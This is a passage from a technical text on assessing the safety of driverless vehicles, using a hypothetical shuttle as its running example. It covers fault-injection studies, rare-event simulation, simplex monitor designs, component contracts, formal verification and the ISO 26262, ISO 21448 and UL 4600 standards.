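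Krishnan (2021), in *An Integrated System Design and Safety Framework for Model-based Safety Assessment*, made this kind of comparison for a system that warns drivers of a collision ahead. Software took the failure modes from the FMEA, injected them in the driving simulator CARLA and fed the results back into the design model. In a scene with a stopped vehicle ahead, 12 of 43 injections violated a safety goal. Nine produced a warning less than 2.1 seconds before the collision, too late to pass the US government's test. Two others would have passed that test but broke one of the system's own goals because the warning came earlier than in the fault-free run, a violation that a check for late warnings alone would have missed.

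### What to inject, and where

A tester can flip a bit in a processor, drop a camera frame or add a phantom pedestrian to the detector's output. Flipping a bit is closer to a physical cause of failure, but it often has no effect. Changing the detector's output tests what happens if it fails, whatever the reason.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the information that a simulated car's control software received about five other vehicles. The car had to find a gap between them at a junction without traffic lights. They ran 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with an injected error. Missed vehicles, blind regions, errors in direction, phantom vehicles and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision.

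Errors in distance reduced the gap to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. This may be partly because the fault model applied one random error per run to all the crossing vehicles, and that error was as likely to make them seem too near as too far. Finding out whether overestimated distances are dangerous would require testing them separately.

The harm also depends on the traffic scene. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle would carry and connected it to a simulator. This setup, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, captures timing problems that a pure simulation can miss. The table shows how often the car completed its task when the camera lost some frames.

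| Scene | 1% of frames lost | 10% of frames lost |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Sharp curve | 100% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% |

A single FMEA severity rating for "camera loses frames" would be wrong for at least one of these scenes. The damage also depended on where the fault was injected. Flipped bits did the least damage in the perception software and the most in the control software, where few later steps remain that could correct an error.

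Engineers needed an estimated 12 hours to prepare the tests behind this table for each type of fault. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them in about 10 minutes per type. For a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, they estimate that this cuts the total time from 440 hours to 203, including 200 hours for the runs themselves. About 89% of the generated tests for this software ran successfully. At the higher loss rates, the scenes ranked in the same order as in the engineers' tests, but the success rate in the worst case was too high, with 62% of overtaking runs succeeding compared with 55% in the engineers' tests.

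### Why random injection finds so little

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used a tool called DriveFI to inject faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. In 2,400 simulated drives with the Nvidia software, they flipped random bits in the results of graphics processor instructions. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang, which a backup system could detect. None of the injected faults created a hazard, nor did any of the roughly 5,000 random experiments they ran over several weeks.

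Most of the faults were masked. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so fresh sensor data soon replace a corrupted value. Tracking and smoothing reduce the remaining error, and on an empty road even a wrong command may do no harm. Hazards appeared only when the errors persisted, for example when the injector held the throttle at its maximum for 20 or 30 frames in a row.

If 2,400 drives with injected faults produce no hazards, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 800 such faults is hazardous in the scenes tested. This is a weak bound for a high-integrity system, and it does not help the engineers find the dangerous faults.

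### Searching for the dangerous faults

Jha and colleagues therefore looked for moments when the car had little room for error. They defined its safety potential as

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance it can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. In one example, a car cuts in on the motorway and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment causes a crash, though the same fault a few seconds earlier might have been harmless.

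To find such moments, they trained a Bayesian network on drives with and without random faults. For each moment of a fault-free drive, the network estimated how the car would be moving one step later if a given variable had a wrong value. The program then recalculated the stopping distance and selected the faults that would reduce a positive δ to zero or less.

Each driving scenario had 98,400 possible faults, one for each combination of 41 fault types and 2,400 moments. Simulating all the faults in one scenario, at nine minutes each, would have taken 615 days. The network searched three scenarios in less than four hours and selected 561 faults, of which 460 proved hazardous in simulation.

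Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. The four hours exclude the 54 hours they spent simulating the selected faults, and the 615 days cover exhaustive simulation of only one of the three scenarios. Correcting for both gives a factor of about 760. That is still a large gain, since picking faults at random from the same list would have found roughly one hazard every four days. Nobody knows how many hazardous faults the network missed, because checking the rejected ones would have taken years.

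The measure of harm also left out the risk of being hit from behind. A hazard meant coming within a metre of an obstacle ahead or drifting 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane. No vehicle followed the test car in any scenario, so braking hard for no reason would have counted as safe. To test the shuttle, the engineers would have to add the van behind it and measure the distance to the van too.

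In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for dangerous bit flips in the neural network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip. They first ranked its weights by their influence on the predicted path, then flipped bits in the top 100 to see which pushed the path furthest forward or sideways. They used STPA to choose when to flip the bits, such as when the car is close behind a slower vehicle and accelerating would be unsafe.

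| Bits flipped | Moment | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random | Chosen by STPA | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Chosen by search | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Chosen by search | Chosen by STPA | 42% | 76% | 85.5% |

Almost all of the increase came from choosing the bits. Choosing the moment added less, perhaps because the "random" moments already came from a part of the drive when the car was travelling fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

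The 85.5% is the search's success rate. To estimate how often cosmic rays or low voltage will cause a crash, the analyst would also need the probability that a fault hits one of the harmful pairs. Standard error-correcting memory can detect, though not repair, two flipped bits in the same word, so a vehicle that responded to the alert might avoid the harm.

### Estimating how often a rare crash happens

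Estimating the rate of rare crashes requires a different kind of simulation, because ordinary runs are too slow, as they were for rare component failures. If a crash has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per run and each run takes nine minutes, one machine would need about 1,700 years to produce 100 crashes.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle in one of every 100,000 runs, and the shuttle hits one in ten of them. The crash probability is 10⁻⁶. The engineers change the simulation so that a pedestrian steps out in half of the runs. They now see about 100 crashes in 2,000 runs, and multiply each by 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, because the event is that much rarer in reality. The estimate is

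100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 2,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The method depends on the engineers knowing which events are dangerous. Suppose the shuttle is just as likely to hit a pedestrian who stops halfway across, but the engineers leave that event at its natural frequency of one in 100,000. It will almost certainly not occur in 2,000 runs. The estimate will then stay at 10⁻⁶ when the true figure is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the engineers will see no sign of the error in the results.

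In real traffic, the dangerous event is often a sequence of moves by several vehicles, which is hard to specify by hand. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to find such sequences (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Their vehicles mostly drove as people do in recorded data, but at certain moments one of them made a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in an early trial because more than 99% of driving moments carry no information about crashes. Training worked when the researchers discarded those moments.

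| Tests of 400 metres on a two-lane motorway | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

Crashes became 20,000 times more common, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100, because some crashes count for much more than others after the correction. The estimate therefore needs about 290 crashes instead of 30. The comparison also leaves out the simulation needed to train the traffic. Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for natural traffic.

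Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, has the more modest aim of finding the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning algorithm controls disturbances such as sensor noise and pedestrian movements. It receives a reward when the system fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, which steers it towards likely failures. This gives engineers a failure scenario to study, but not an estimate of the failure rate.

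### Driving models without separate parts

The shuttle has a list of obstacles that a tester can alter. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands, so it may have no such list. Testers have to change the images, the network's weights or the traffic instead.

Yuan and Kurdahi included a simple model of this kind, PilotNet, which only keeps a car in its lane. With 10% of camera frames missing, it completed 90% of ordinary lane-following runs and 85% of runs with sharp curves. They injected computing faults only into the software with separate parts, so PilotNet has no equivalent ranking of where such faults do the most damage.

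*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests two more capable models, UniAD and VAD, in a simulator. A generative model produces realistic camera images, and another program picks the movements of nearby vehicles that are hardest for the tested model to handle. Both models did well in steady traffic, but their scores and completion rates fell significantly in adversarial traffic.

Generated images are useful here because these driving models learned from real camera images and may behave differently on ordinary computer graphics. But the generator can also introduce errors, such as blurring a cyclist in a way no camera would, and the driving model may then fail because of a flaw it would not meet on the road. Good scores for image realism do not rule this out. A more direct check would be to regenerate recorded drives and see whether the model plans the same path from the generated images as from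 the originals.

### Measuring how errors spread

On paper, the analyst traces failures with fixed rules, such as "a camera omission is harmless if the radar works". Injection can show how often an error in one component actually leads to an error in the next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, estimate this from the times at which errors occur. They model the error rate of a component at time t as

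λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tⱼ)).

λ₀ is the rate of errors that the component makes by itself. Each earlier error in the preceding stage, at time tⱼ, raises the rate by α, and this effect fades at a speed set by β, so one such error causes α/β further errors on average.

Suppose the shuttle's fusion software makes 0.01 errors per second by itself and the camera detector makes 0.2. If α is 0.2 per second and β is 2 per second, each camera error causes 0.1 fusion errors on average. The total fusion error rate is then 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03 per second, and the camera causes two thirds of it. Improving the fusion software could remove at most a third of its errors. The engineers can test this breakdown by giving the fusion software perfect camera reports in simulation, which should cut its error rate to 0.01 per second.

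The data do not show which errors spread from elsewhere, so the method estimates the probability that each earlier error caused each later one. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of errors. Pan and colleagues reduce it by dividing the record into shorter periods and ignoring links between errors in different periods. In their longest simulation, using 100 periods gave nearly the same accuracy as the full calculation, but using 500 lowered the estimate of α to 0.25, compared with a true value of 0.3.

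They then injected errors into a simulated car's camera and lidar detectors at rates meant to represent snow, rain and fog. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in locating objects over the last 20 seconds. Simpler models that ignored the spread of errors did about as well as the new method when the bad weather was constant, but the new method was clearly better when the bad weather came and went.

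It has not been tested on data from real vehicles, and it predicts perception errors, not crashes. It also assumes that errors pass only from one stage to the next, and that parallel detectors err independently once the weather is taken into account. A bent bracket that misaligns both shuttle detectors would violate the second assumption.

### What the simulator leaves out

If the analyst who wrote the FMEA also writes the list of faults to inject, a hazard missing from the FMEA will probably be missing from the list too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only flipped bits, not sensor errors, communication failures or software bugs. The shuttle's engineers could ask someone who has not seen the FMEA to write part of the list, and could add faults from repair records themselves.

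A simulation can make a fault look harmless if its simulated people react faster than real ones. In the earlier example, the monitor's needless stop led to a collision because the driver of the van behind took 1.5 seconds to react. If the simulated driver always reacts in half a second, the van stops with 4 metres to spare, and the engineers would wrongly record the needless stop as safe. They should draw reaction times from measurements of real drivers, including distracted ones. Feng and colleagues based their simulated traffic on recorded driving, but their tests varied only the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, so the results provide little evidence about pedestrians or rain.

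Some failures occur only in the simulator. Some of the tests that Yuan and Kurdahi generated using a language model without further training began with vehicles overlapping or in a deadlock. Those problems are easy to spot, but a small error in a tyre model is not. DriveFI's stopping distances ignored skidding, slopes and weather, so a fault that would cause a crash on a wet hill could have been classed as safe.

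Engineers can repeat a sample of the simulated runs on a test track, including some that ended safely. If they repeat only the crashes, they will find the simulator's false alarms but none of the dangers it missed. A track test with virtual traffic checks the real brakes and steering but not whether the sensors would detect a real cyclist, so some runs need physical dummies.

### When prediction and test disagree

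If a predicted failure does no harm in the test, the analyst should first check that the fault took effect, since software may never read a corrupted value. The scene may also have been too easy to reveal the harm. Of the 561 faults that DriveFI's network predicted to be dangerous, 101 caused no hazard in simulation, and 31 of the 43 injections in the collision warning test violated no safety goal. The analyst may need to narrow such an entry instead of deleting it. If the shuttle's tracker keeps a pedestrian in memory for half a second, "fusion leaves out an obstacle" could become "fusion leaves out an obstacle for more than half a second".

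Lowering the calculated risk takes more evidence. If the engineers disable the monitor, inject 300 typical fusion failures in representative scenes, and the shuttle brakes every time, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such failures prevent braking. This would reduce the calculated contribution of {F, M} from 10⁻⁹ per hour to less than 10⁻¹¹. But the total risk is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly all of it from the brake controller, so it would have been more useful to use the 300 runs to test that controller.

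Harm that nobody predicted is more urgent. The analyst can compare the run with the fault-free one, find the first value that differs, and follow the error from there until it spreads in a way the analysis's rules don't predict. Suppose the engineers make the planner fail by overloading its computer, the monitor fails to stop the shuttle, and they discover that the monitor runs on the same computer. If that computer fails once every 100,000 hours, the fault tree gains a single-failure cut set with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the calculated rate of failing to brake rises elevenfold.

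## Designing the system so that it can be analysed

Once the engineers have found that the planner and the monitor share a computer, giving the monitor its own is quicker than working out every way in which an overloaded planner might disturb the monitor. The change removes that cut set and leaves much less to predict. Other design choices also reduce the analysis needed, but they require lower speed, more hardware or fewer hours of service.

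### A simple monitor over a complex planner

In the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify drives the vehicle. A much simpler controller, which engineers can verify, takes over when the vehicle gets close to danger.

The monitor has to take over early enough for the shuttle to stop. Under its corrected rule, it brakes when less than 1.2 seconds remain before a collision. At 12 metres per second, that is 14.4 metres from a standing pedestrian. The monitor checks ten times a second, so it may react a tenth of a second late. If the brakes take another tenth to build up pressure, the shuttle travels 2.4 metres during the two delays, leaving exactly the 12 metres it needs to stop.

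If the shuttle can stop now, and the monitor lets it drive on only when it will still be able to stop after the next check, then it can always stop. This argument holds regardless of why the planner failed to brake, but it depends on the shuttle's speed. At 15 metres per second the shuttle would have 15 metres left and need almost 19 to stop, so the monitor has to enforce the speed limit as well.

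The analyst can now replace the planner, fusion and detector branches of the fault tree with a single event X, "the main system fails to brake for an obstacle, for whatever reason":

T = B ∨ (M ∧ X).

The analyst needs a limit on how often X occurs rather than a list of planner failures. The earlier value for M covered only a monitor that is out of order. If a working monitor also misses one emergency in 100, as in the false-alarm example, X may occur at most once in a million hours to keep the combination below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers could show this with 95% confidence by driving three million hours without the monitor having to step in. If there were no monitor, they would need 300 million hours. Three million hours is still 300 days of driving for a thousand shuttles that run ten hours a day. This shuttle would probably fail the test, because its main system fails about once every 48,000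 hours.

### Monitoring a whole aircraft

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, applies similar reasoning to airliners in which automation replaces one of the two pilots. A conventional monitor compares one function's behaviour with its requirements, but a learned function may have no such requirements, and the remaining pilot can also make mistakes. The report therefore proposes monitoring the state of the whole aircraft and its surroundings against models of safe flight, which engineers would build from regulations and flying handbooks.

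They limit the risk per unit of time to

c₁ × F_A × P_M1 + c₂ × P_M2.

F_A is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and automation, gets into an unsafe condition. P_M1 is the probability that the monitor misses it, P_M2 is the probability of a false alarm, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Alves and colleagues suggest a P_M1 of at most 0.1, a number they admit to "plucking from the air". They argue that engineers could meet it by being 90% confident that the monitor is perfect, because even if an imperfect monitor missed every danger, the probability of a miss would be only 0.1.

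For a simple monitor, this confidence could come from proofs and reviews instead of millions of flying hours. But every aircraft would carry the same monitor, so a flaw in it would leave the whole fleet unprotected in the same situation.

They also want no more than one false alarm per aircraft per year, or roughly 10⁻⁴ per hour, because pilots may ignore real warnings after too many false ones. They call this combination demanding, since a more cautious monitor is likely to raise more false alarms.

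### What the monitor still shares

The shared brake controller contributes 10⁻⁶ per hour however good the monitor is. If the monitor could apply a separate, reliable parking brake, that contribution would fall to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, most of it from the one emergency in 100 that the monitor misses.

That figure is an average over all emergencies, but the monitor is needed only in those the main system has mishandled, which may be harder than average. If fog or an unusual wheelchair can hide a person from both systems, the monitor might miss 30 of every 100 emergencies that the main system mishandles, and the combination of X and M would be 30 times as likely as calculated. A different type of sensor helps only if it works in the scenes where the main system fails. Testers can check this by running the monitor on the cases the main system missed.

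The monitor can also take over at a bad moment. If it brakes while the planner is steering around a parked car, the shuttle may stop diagonally across the oncoming lane. To prevent this, engineers can require the planner to submit a safe way of stopping with every plan. The monitor checks both, and if it rejects the next plan, it carries out the last stop it approved. If the monitor hands back control as soon as the gap widens, the planner may accelerate into the same danger, so the monitor should keep braking until the shuttle has stopped.

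### Stopping failures from spreading

Running two programs on separate computers isolates them most thoroughly, but engineers can also partition one computer. Each program gets its own memory and fixed time slots, so an overloaded planner uses up only its own time. The analyst no longer has to trace how a bug in one program might corrupt another. Both programs still stop if the processor or its power supply fails, so partitioning suits fusion and the planner better than the planner and the monitor.

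Engineers can also build components that fail silently, meaning that they send either a correct output or none. Two processors do the same calculation and send nothing if their results differ. Receivers discard any message with an old time stamp, so a late output also counts as missing. This design would cut the fusion component's propagation rules from 49 to four, because each detector's report would be either correct or missing.

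The comparison finds only faults that affect the two processors differently. If two copies of a detector both miss a wheelchair user, their outputs match and the comparison finds no fault. The comparison also reduces availability. The pair stops producing output when either processor fails, so the component stops working about twice as often as it would with one processor.

A component that goes silent when it fails is safe only if something else can take over. When an airliner loses its airspeed data, the autopilot and autothrottle typically disconnect and abruptly hand control to the pilots, as happened on Air France flight 447 before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Alves and colleagues would prefer the automation to hold the previous pitch and thrust, as pilots are advised to do, and to signal that it is operating outside certified conditions. The shuttle can tolerate a silent camera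 detector because it still has radar, but a silent brake controller is as dangerous as a broken one.

### Contracts between components

A contract states what a component guarantees and what it must assume to do so. Alves and colleagues use contracts to decide which components an analyst can study separately. The autopilot and the radios are independent if neither's assumptions concern what the other guarantees. The flight management system relies on the autopilot but not the other way round, so engineers can establish the autopilot's guarantees first and then use them to analyse the flight management system. Components that rely on each other, such as the localisation and mapping software in the earlier example, need a joint analysis.

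The shuttle's monitor assumes that the brakes can slow the shuttle by 6 metres per second every second. If a leak in one brake circuit halves that deceleration, the assumption is false and the monitor guarantees nothing. Any component that relies on the monitor then loses its own guarantee. To avoid such "domino" failures, Alves and colleagues recommend stepped contracts, in which a weaker assumption still supports a weaker guarantee.

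| State of the brakes | Deceleration the brake controller guarantees | Speed up to which the monitor guarantees a stop for a standing person it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work | 6 m/s² | 12 m/s |
| One circuit has failed | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s |
| Both circuits have failed | None | None, so the shuttle must not set off |

The brake controller has to report its current step, and the shuttle has to slow down when the step changes. The analyst can then check three rows instead of tracing the effects of a leaking pipe through every component.

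Contracts for learned components are harder to write. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, describes contracts whose assumptions may cover weather, sensor quality and delays, and whose guarantees may be bounds on error instead of promises of correctness. A component should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. Such a contract records what engineers expect of the component but does not prove that the component meets it. The shuttle can measure fog and report that its camera is unreliable, but a detector trained on too few pictures of wheelchair users will not detect the gap in its training.

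### Fewer situations and fewer ways out

A narrower operating domain leaves fewer combinations of conditions to test. If the shuttle runs only on a fixed route in daylight and stays in the depot in fog and snow, three kinds of weather, two lighting conditions and three road layouts might remain. With the same four types of road user, that makes 72 combinations instead of 480. At 3,000 encounters per combination, the number of test encounters needed falls from 1.44 million to 216,000. However, the operator can no longer run the shuttle at night or in snow, when some passengers may need it most.

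Snow can also start halfway along the route, so the shuttle needs a safe response when conditions fall outside its operating domain. Engineers could allow only three fallback actions: stopping in the lane, continuing at walking pace to the next marked bay, and staying put until the remote operator releases the brakes. With 72 kinds of situation, the analyst would have 216 cases to examine. If the planner could generate a new emergency manoeuvre each time, the analyst could not list the cases in advance.

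In some places, such as a railway crossing, the shuttle has no safe fallback. It can avoid most of this danger by entering a crossing only when there is room for it on the far side. This rule does not help if a reflection causes the monitor to stop the shuttle on the tracks. At the earlier rate of 3.6 false stops per 1,000 hours, a shuttle that spends a thousandth of its time on crossings would be stopped there about once every 280,000 hours. A route without crossings may be cheaper than analysing the consequences of such a stop.

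### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

A monitor simple enough to verify recognises little of what it detects, so it brakes for things a driver would ignore. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this unnecessary braking while keeping the proof of safety.

They build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which checks a learned driving system with a conventional lidar program. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

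y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.3 metres, it would detect anything at least 70 centimetres tall at 20 metres. From this engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. But the program does not know which lane an obstacle is in, and its only response is a full stop.

Bansal and colleagues add two-way communication between the safety layer and the learned system. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the learned system the reason, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and asks for another action. It checks the new proposal and brakes only if that also fails. The learned system also sends its estimate of the lane boundaries to the safety layer, which then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

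Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified outputs. To find exceptions, Bansal and colleagues model the software as a network in which faults pass from one function to the next with some probability. The safety layer may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector it is checking, because one fault could then cause both to fail. They also exclude anything that depends on that detector, which would create a loop that their model does not cover. Lane detection is acceptable because neither it nor the obstacle detector receives the other's output.

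In the table, f₁ is the probability that a lane error directly causes unsafe behaviour, f₂ is the probability that an uncorrected obstacle error does so, and f₃ is the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer.

| What has failed | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

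Synergistic Simplex gives the same guarantee as Perception Simplex if only obstacle detection fails, but less protection if lane detection fails too. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability of unsafe behaviour when both fail is 0.92 without a safety layer, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex. For example, a misplaced lane line could make the Synergistic Simplex safety layer ignore a pedestrian for whom Perception Simplex would have stopped.

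How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. "Independent" here means only that neither function takes input from the other. In the tested system, both outputs come from the same learned model and the same sensors, so a scene that makes one fail could well make the other fail. Bansal and colleagues exclude double failures from the guarantees of both designs, which is consistent, but an analyst would still have to estimate how often they occur.

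The guarantee also depends on the sensors and brakes working, and it covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. This makes it useful on motorways with separated traffic, but it does not cover a pedestrian walking into the shuttle's path.

Bansal and colleagues simulated missed obstacles by recording the car's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each configuration ten times.

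| | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex, lane link only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time for completed runs with the obstacle in the next lane | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

The lane link removed most of the needless stops, but completed runs still took almost 50% longer than with the learned system alone. The driving model in these tests could not accept constraints from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested the link that sends those constraints in another simulator with a different planner. There, the car found a way past an obstacle in its lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has tested both links together in one vehicle.

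### Proving the software correct

The simplex argument works only if the monitor's program does what its designers intended. Engineers can prove this mathematically, and language models have recently made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

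EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that took existing tests, which feed programs large numbers of unusual inputs, and turned them into statements about every possible input under 64 MB. The proofs cover 239 entry points into software libraries and show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They do not rule out other bugs, and Claude could not prove some of the targets.

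The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is too many for people to review by hand, but they don't need to. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The approach is not limited to RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a checked proof of the complete behaviour of a Linux program on x86, a far more widely used type of processor.

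Proving that the monitor never crashes would remove one cause of M. Engineers could also prove that it sends a stop command within a tenth of a second whenever the measured distance and speed leave less than 1.2 seconds. But that proof would take the measured distance as given, so if the sensor reports 40 metres for a pedestrian 10 metres away, a correct program will let the shuttle drive on. A proof about software also doesn't account for wet leaves on the road unless somebody adds them to the model as an assumption about braking.

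The rule itself may also be wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. Engineers could have proved that the monitor's original program always braked when the gap fell below 14 metres, and the program would still have caused the collision with the van.

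### Why the detector is harder to prove

Engineers can also prove some properties of neural networks. Typically, they try to prove that a detector will still find the pedestrian in one image if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of these two behaviours to rule out. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but driving systems use much larger networks. Bansal and colleagues conclude that current methods do not scale to them, and Zheng and colleagues report severe difficulties with large foundation models.

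The other problem is deciding what to prove, and more computing power would not solve it. No formula separates all images of pedestrians from all other images. A proof about small pixel changes shows that they will not alter the detector's answer for one picture, but that answer may still be wrong. The proof also gives little evidence about how the detector will respond to the same person seen from another angle.

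Designers can use networks small enough to verify. Alves and colleagues discuss an experimental autopilot with as many as 14 small learned functions, coordinated by a simple flow chart. Each network has one hidden layer with few neurons, so formal analysis may be feasible. But they suspect that the networks are small because their tasks are oversimplified, since the function for dealing with a fire learned from a single scenario. Zheng and colleagues instead propose having large networks produce an explicit description of the scene and concentrating proofs on the components that use it. The shuttle already works this way, using a list of obstacles, but its analyst still needs test evidence that the list is correct.

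### The price in speed and service

Restricting what a shuttle does can make it easier to analyse but less useful. If the engineers lower its speed limit from 12 to 8 metres per second, its stopping distance falls from 12 metres to just over 5, but a six-kilometre trip takes 750 seconds instead of 500, not counting stops. The operator then needs 50% more shuttles to keep the same timetable. Components also have 50% more time to fail on each trip, so a design that meets its hourly failure target may be more likely to fail per trip, although collisions at the lower speed would usually be less severe.

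Cautious interventions can also create hazards later in the trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most safety filters check for immediate dangers such as collisions but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. A filter might approve a detour that is safe at every moment but leaves the shuttle with too little charge to reach the depot. The engineers should therefore have the monitor also check the remaining range, even though every added check makes the monitor harder to verify.

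## Deciding when the analysis is enough

The engineers' list of possible failures will never be complete, however simple they make the shuttle. An assessor, who should be independent of the project, has to decide whether the engineers have done enough. They present the assessor with a safety case, which contains their argument and evidence that the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on its route.

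### What the standards require

ISO 26262 has scales for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). The shuttle's failure to brake for a pedestrian gets the worst rating on all three because the injury could be fatal, pedestrians cross often and no driver can step in. The failure is therefore rated ASIL D.

A needless emergency stop needs its own rating. If it could cause severe but survivable injuries (S2) and vans often follow closely (E4), the rating is ASIL B when most of the van drivers can react in time (C2) and ASIL C when they can't (C3). An assessor who finds only one rating for "braking failure" knows that the engineers haven't rated needless stops separately.

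A hazard with a low rating can still need further analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes a hands-off driving feature that could switch on where it should not. Its engineers rated this hazard QM, the lowest rating in ISO 26262, because the driver was still responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated the same hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, so they had to assess the remaining risk separately.

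Developers applying ISO 21448 can choose among several principles for acceptable risk. For example, they may show that the vehicle is at least as safe as what it replaces, or that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. These principles can lead to different decisions. A shuttle that injures fewer people than the buses it replaces meets the first principle, but it fails the second if its monitor still causes collisions by stopping it unnecessarily for cyclists and a small software change would prevent those collisions.

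ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, and ARP4761A describes how to assess the safety of civil aircraft.

| Document | Single failures | Combinations | False activation | When the work may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | At ASIL D, at most 1% of the relevant hardware failure rate may come from faults that defeat a safety goal alone | Hidden faults that matter only with a second fault, and shared causes | A hazard with its own rating | Each safety goal has the evidence its level requires |
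| ISO 21448 | One weakness and one triggering condition can be enough to require action | Several triggering conditions at once | Counts even if nothing is faulty | The remaining risk meets the chosen criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of the AI component and their causes, such as gaps in training data | Left largely to the vehicle-level analysis | False detections count as errors | A safety argument supports the component, and monitoring continues in use |
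| UL 4600 | The safety case must explain how the vehicle copes | Claims of independence need evidence | Covered wherever it is hazardous | An independent assessor accepts the case, with no fixed numerical pass mark |
| ARP4761A | FMEA, in support of the rule against catastrophic single failures | Fault trees and common cause analysis | Assessed alongside loss of the function | Each failure condition meets the limit for its severity |

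None of the five gives a failure rate for a whole driverless vehicle. A 2022 European Union regulation on automated driving comes closer by suggesting an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify using another measure.

### How long a test would take

Suppose the shuttle's dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

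λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

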